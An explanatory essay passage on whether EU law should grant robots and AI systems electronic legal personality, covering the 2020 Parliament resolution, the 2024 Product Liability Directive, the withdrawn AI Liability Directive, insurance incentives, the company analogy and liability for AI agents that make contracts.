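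Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher who had no part in the open letter, agreed in comments to Gizmodo that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". She also said that unpredictable behaviour was nothing new, since cats make their own decisions and nobody holds them legally responsible.

By May 2026 Bryson's objection had become more political. Her post *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* is a reply to a correspondent who was working on a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. She wrote that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so giving any artefact legal personhood would break justice and democracy. She asserted the first claim in the post and left its defence to her other papers.

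Her second reason, which does not depend on that claim, is that anything a company can manufacture and quickly copy would become, she wrote, "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. A company could then create a thousand legal persons by copying a file, and each could own property and make contracts to serve the company's interests. That would be abuse on a much larger scale than a manufacturer avoiding paying damages.

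## Where the two sides part, and what EU law did instead

The EU has not created electronic persons, and the European Parliament dropped the idea within four years. In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the Parliament wrote that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" and that any change in the law should start by making clear that they have none. Members adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

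In recital A, members also stated Muller's premise that liability gives people an economic reason to avoid causing harm. It is hard to tell whether they took this from her. Their listed background documents include Nevejans's study and the reports of both expert groups, but not the EESC's 2017 opinion.

### Can ordinary liability rules close the gap?

Supporters of electronic personality argued that a learning machine can cause harm that nobody could foresee and no defect explains. In 2020 the European Parliament answered that such harm is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". It accepted that tracing the harm to a particular human decision might be impossible in practice, but said the law could avoid that problem by holding liable whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk.

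The Parliament attached a draft regulation aimed at operators, meaning those who benefit from a system's use and have some control over its risks, such as a firm that runs delivery robots. Operators of high-risk systems would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable, even if they showed that they had been careful or that the machine had acted autonomously. For other systems, the law would presume that the operator was at fault. If the care robot in the earlier example was not on the high-risk list, its owner could avoid paying the visitor with the broken hip by proving they had chosen a suitable robot, monitored it and installed every update.

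In September 2022 the Commission proposed a revision of the product liability directive and a separate AI Liability Directive, rather than adopting this plan unchanged. Only the revision became law, as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024).

The new directive treats software as a product, so manufacturers can be liable for faulty programs as they are for other faulty goods. Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive eases that burden. If the visitor has a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, and must presume a defect if it refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the visitor need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.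 The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can still argue that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. So a manufacturer that can still update the care robot gains little by showing that the robot worked well when it was sold.

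The visitor would now have a good chance of winning, but could still lose in two ways. A court might decide that the robot had no defect because it was as safe as people are entitled to expect. Or the manufacturer might prove that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the robot was under its control. This second defence leaves almost the clearest case of the responsibility gap in place, since it covers dangers that nobody could have discovered.

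EU countries can remove that defence, however. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national plans, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany will keep it for most products. The visitor's claim might therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany on the same facts.

Several other kinds of harm remain hard to compensate under the directive:

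- **Lost money.** Financial losses count only if they result from an injury, damaged property or destroyed data. An applicant whom a biased system turns down for a loan would usually have no claim.
- **Damage to businesses.** Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, and not for property they use exclusively for work.
- **Harm before release.** A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.
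- **Bankrupt manufacturers.** Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot collect, but do not have to.

Victims can still rely on national law in such cases, usually by proving fault. The AI Liability Directive would have made this easier. According to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable presumption that an AI system caused the damage and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). In May the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, and its notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared on 6 October.

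A year later, members of the Parliament were arguing about new AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quoted a Green member who said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

The revised product directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A care robot sold in 2025 generally stays under the old rules, even if it keeps learning after the sale. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction.

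Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many looked likely to be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian blog post about software and liability. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The delays matter because a victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

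Court cases could settle much of this dispute. The directive requires member states to publish final appeal judgments and the Commission to collect them in a public database. If claimants repeatedly prove that a robot hurt them and still lose because nobody is liable, the gap is real. But this would not by itself justify electronic persons, because a legislature could instead remove the defence, as Finland does. For physical injuries, opponents of electronic personality currently have the better argument.

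### Does the manufacturer still have a reason to take care?

In the earlier example, a flat €1 million payment into the robots' fund made it cheaper for the manufacturer to let its delivery robots cause €5 million of injuries than to spend €2 million fixing them.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer must buy insurance for its electronic persons, and that the insurer knows about the defect. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, the premium would be €5 million for the defective fleet and nothing for the repaired one. The manufacturer would fix the defect even though the robots, not the manufacturer, owed the damages.

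The incentive can also disappear even if robots are not made electronic persons. The option in paragraph 59(c) of the 2017 resolution would have let manufacturers cap their liability for property damage by paying into a fund. Suppose the defect causes €5 million of damage in warehouse fires rather than injuries. If the manufacturer can owe no more than a flat €1 million contribution, it has the same reason to do nothing as in Muller's case.

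| What the manufacturer pays | If it fixes the defect | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The robots are liable, with a flat payment to their fund | €3 million | €1 million |
| The robots are liable, with insurance priced to the risk | €2 million | €5 million |
| The manufacturer is liable, but only up to a flat payment | €3 million | €1 million |

The manufacturer's incentive therefore depends on whether its costs rise with the harm, and electronic personality is compatible with either answer.

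Muller's side can reply that insurers may not be able to price the risk. The European Parliament noted in 2020 that insurers lacked data on AI accidents. It feared that an insurance market left to itself would offer one-size-fits-all policies with very high premiums and "the wrong incentives". If half of all manufacturers have the defect and insurers cannot tell which, each might pay a premium of €2.5 million. Fixing the defect would then cost a manufacturer €2 million without lowering its premium. Insurers could raise premiums after accidents, but by then people would already have been hurt.

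Ordinary liability has the same weakness, since manufacturers also insure themselves. But a liable manufacturer still owes whatever its policy does not cover. If the law makes an electronic person liable instead of the manufacturer, nobody owes the rest. This is a stronger argument for Muller's position than the flat payment, because it applies even where insurance is compulsory.

Owners could also strip the robot of its assets, for example by withdrawing its earnings every evening as a "management fee". The law could require a minimum fund or let courts hold the owner liable. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman suggested that an AI system might not deserve separate personhood if someone could use it to shield themselves from liability.

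The Parliament's 2020 draft rejected legal personality but contained a similar danger. It capped an operator's strict liability for death or injury at €2 million, and people hurt by the same operation of a system had to share that sum. If one accident injured ten people and each had a claim worth €500,000, each would receive €200,000. The operator would pay €2 million instead of €5 million, no more than the fix would have cost. According to the draft's recitals, the regulation would have overridden product liability law where the only operator was also the producer. A manufacturer that ran its own robots might therefore have benefited from the cap.

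The 2024 directive is stricter. Article 15 prevents contracts and national law from limiting what a liable business owes the injured person. A country that created electronic persons therefore could not use them to release a manufacturer from liability for a defective product. The robot could only be liable alongside the manufacturer. This rules out the transfer of liability that Muller feared, at least for harm the directive covers.

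The directive does not make insurance compulsory or otherwise guarantee that the manufacturer can pay damages. A start-up with €1 million in assets can lose only €1 million, even if its robots cause €5 million of harm. A national compensation scheme might pay the victims without giving the start-up more reason to prevent accidents.

No one can test these predictions directly without electronic persons, but the insurance market offers indirect evidence. Muller's objection becomes weaker if insurers charge careless robot manufacturers much more than careful ones, and stronger if they cannot tell the difference or refuse to offer cover. The Commission's evaluation of the directive, due by 9 December 2030, must cover the availability of product liability insurance and will go to the EESC, among others.

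### Is a company a fair comparison?

The EESC's claim that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company is wrong if "responsible" means having to pay. Suppose two investors own a bakery company with €20,000 in assets, and its contaminated cream makes customers ill. The customers win €300,000 in damages and the company goes bankrupt. The investors lose what they put in, but normally owe nothing more. If no individual was careless, the customers may never recover the remaining €280,000.

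Courts can pierce the corporate veil and make the owners pay, but Chesterman described this as a safeguard against abuse that applies only "in limited circumstances". People often form a company to protect investors, he noted, and the usual justification is that this encourages investment and entrepreneurship. Another safeguard is the "Ltd" in a company's name, which warns people who deal with the company. That helps a supplier deciding whether to give the bakery credit, but not a pedestrian run over by its van.

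The committee's claim is more accurate as a description of who is in charge. Under most company laws, directors can delegate work to an AI system but remain responsible for managing the company. Most countries also require directors to be human, although some let another company serve as a director. A Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that it had put a program called Vital on its board, but the appointment had no legal effect, and the firm later admitted that it treated Vital only as an observer.

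"Always" may be too strong for control as well. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that a person in the United States could set up a limited liability company, add an AI system as a member and then resign, leaving no humans in it. Chesterman thought this required a "somewhat tortured interpretation" of the law.

The human managers matter because penalties on a company are aimed at them. Chesterman wrote that a fine could influence an AI system too, but only if the system was programmed to maximise economic gain without regard for the law itself. This slightly weakens Bryson's claim that no penalty can matter to a machine, since a trading system built to maximise profit might avoid actions that lead to fines, though it would still break the law whenever that was more profitable.

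The academic case for limited personhood does not depend on robots resembling humans. In *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo distinguish what a robot is from what a legal status could do. On the functional view, the law treats companies as persons because doing so is useful, and it could do the same for some robots if that were useful too.

Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar, adds that liability and personhood are separate questions. Avila Negri (2021) discusses this point in *Robot as Legal Person*. A legislature could make manufacturers strictly liable without deciding whether robots are persons. It could also let a robot hold an insured fund and be sued, while leaving the manufacturer fully liable. Muller's incentive argument is a weak objection to the second arrangement.

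It is hard to find a practical use for such a status. It could give the visitor with the broken hip a single defendant, instead of a manufacturer, a software supplier and an importer who blame one another. But under the 2024 directive, a victim can already recover the full amount from any one of the liable businesses and leave them to divide the cost. Chesterman thought the gaps that personhood was supposed to fill were "often overstated".

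Avila Negri objected that advocates borrow the company model as if it had no problems. One problem is that the manufacturer is usually a company, so limited liability already protects its investors. Electronic personality could give them a second layer of protection. To justify it, supporters would need to show that fear of liability is stopping manufacturers from building useful robots, and that ordinary insurance cannot solve this. Such evidence would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about whether robots resemble companies.

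### AI agents that make contracts

In 2017 the Parliament was already worried about machines that choose trading partners and negotiate terms. AI agents, which carry out tasks for users with little supervision, have made that concern more practical.

But an agent does not need to be a person to make a binding contract. Chesterman pointed out that trading algorithms already make agreements with one another on behalf of humans and companies. Autonomy may complicate some rules, such as those on mistakes, but he thought courts could resolve this without creating new legal persons.

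Lost money is the harder problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that under the new directive, a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear its agent's losses. If an agent orders €40,000 of the wrong steel for a small builder, the directive gives the builder no claim, so the outcome depends mainly on the builder's contract with the agent's seller.

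This supports the view that existing rules leave some victims uncompensated, but it adds little to the case for electronic personality. The builder knows who sold the agent. If the agent were a legal person, the builder could sue it, but someone would have to fund it, and a seller that refuses to bear the losses has little reason to provide the money. A rule against contract terms that shift such losses to customers would help more. The Parliament's 2020 draft would have voided agreements that limited a victim's rights under the draft.

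AI agents have also renewed interest in liability for harm that occurs before a system is released. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) wrote that recent incidents had intensified the debate over who is responsible, including during testing. She interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawn directive and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the businesses behind an AI system.

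Electronic personality would be most useful for an agent that keeps trading after its operator has disappeared. The money in its account might then be all that victims could recover, and they could sue the agent if the law treated it as the owner. But a legislature could let courts seize the account without making the agent a person. Giving such agents the right to own property would also make it easier to create them on purpose, which is close to the danger Bryson described in 2026.
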